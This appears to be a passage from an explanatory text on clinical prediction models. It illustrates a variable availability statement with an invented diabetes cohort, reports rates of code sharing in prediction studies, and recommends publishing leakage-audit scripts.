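Published papers seldom have room for a full audit table. Ramadan and colleagues propose that articles include a brief variable availability statement, which gives the source and timing assumptions for each class of variable and explains how these fit the intended clinical use. A statement for the invented cohort might read as follows.

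The model predicts new type 2 diabetes in the five years after a check-up. It runs when the blood results arrive, within seven days of the visit. Nurses measured waist and weight at the 2015 visit, and participants answered the questions on health, mood and habits the same day. Changes in weight and smoking also use data from the 2010 visit. The laboratory measured glucose in fresh samples. Prescriptions come from family doctors' records and predate the visit, as do the diagnoses of polycystic ovary syndrome and diabetes in pregnancy. The model uses no other diagnosis codes, no counts of tests or referrals, and nothing recorded after the blood results arrived. It does not apply to people who have known diabetes, whose two blood tests both reach the diagnostic threshold, or who take insulin, or metformin for anything except polycystic ovary syndrome. A clinic that uses the model must take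 blood from every patient, see their current prescriptions and ask whether any weight loss was deliberate.

The statement's last two sentences are probably the most useful to a clinic, because they describe what the clinic has to do before the model's published accuracy can apply to its own patients. A reviewer can also compare the statement with the feature list and ask about any column it doesn't cover. A team that had not read its database's warnings about diagnosis codes could still write a confident but mistaken statement.

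### Sharing the code

A paper may list "highest glucose" among its predictors, but only the code will show whether the calculation included the 2020 visit. In *AI helps researchers investigate how thousands of medical studies share code* (Bwiza Gihana Deborah, 2026), Tom Pollard, a research scientist at MIT, points out that choices made during a study affect the results and that a methods section can hold only so much detail.

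Few researchers publish their code. Sounack, Giancotti and colleagues (2026), in *Code Sharing In Prediction Model Research*, used a language model to screen articles that cited TRIPOD+AI or the older TRIPOD, and checked the results by hand for 500 of them. Of 3,967 prediction studies, 482 (12.2%) shared code. In 2025 the share was 15.8% overall, 29.7% among articles citing TRIPOD+AI, which encourages code sharing, and 11.8% among those citing TRIPOD, which has no such item. TRIPOD+AI may have led more researchers to share code, or those who cite it may work in fields where sharing is normal. Researchers who cite any reporting guideline are probably more careful than average, so the share among all prediction studies may be lower.

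Shared code is often hard to reuse. A review of 380 code collections found that 80.5% had an introductory file, 37.6% listed the other software needed and 3.9% included tests. A press release, OncLive's *AI-Assisted Scoping Review of Code Sharing in Clinical Prediction Model Research* (2026), describes the code as rarely reproducible. That goes beyond the evidence, because the review assessed the files without running them. The same group is developing TRIPOD-Code, a reporting guideline for code, and the *Protocol for development of a reporting guideline* (2026) sets out plans for a checklist with guidance.

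The most valuable parts of a leakage audit to publish are the scripts that build the label and the features, and the test that deletes later visits and compares the results. None of these requires releasing patients' data. If the analyst adds a small file of made-up patients so that others can run the scripts, the analyst should state in the file itself that the patients are made up, in case someone downloads it without the paper and trains a model on it.
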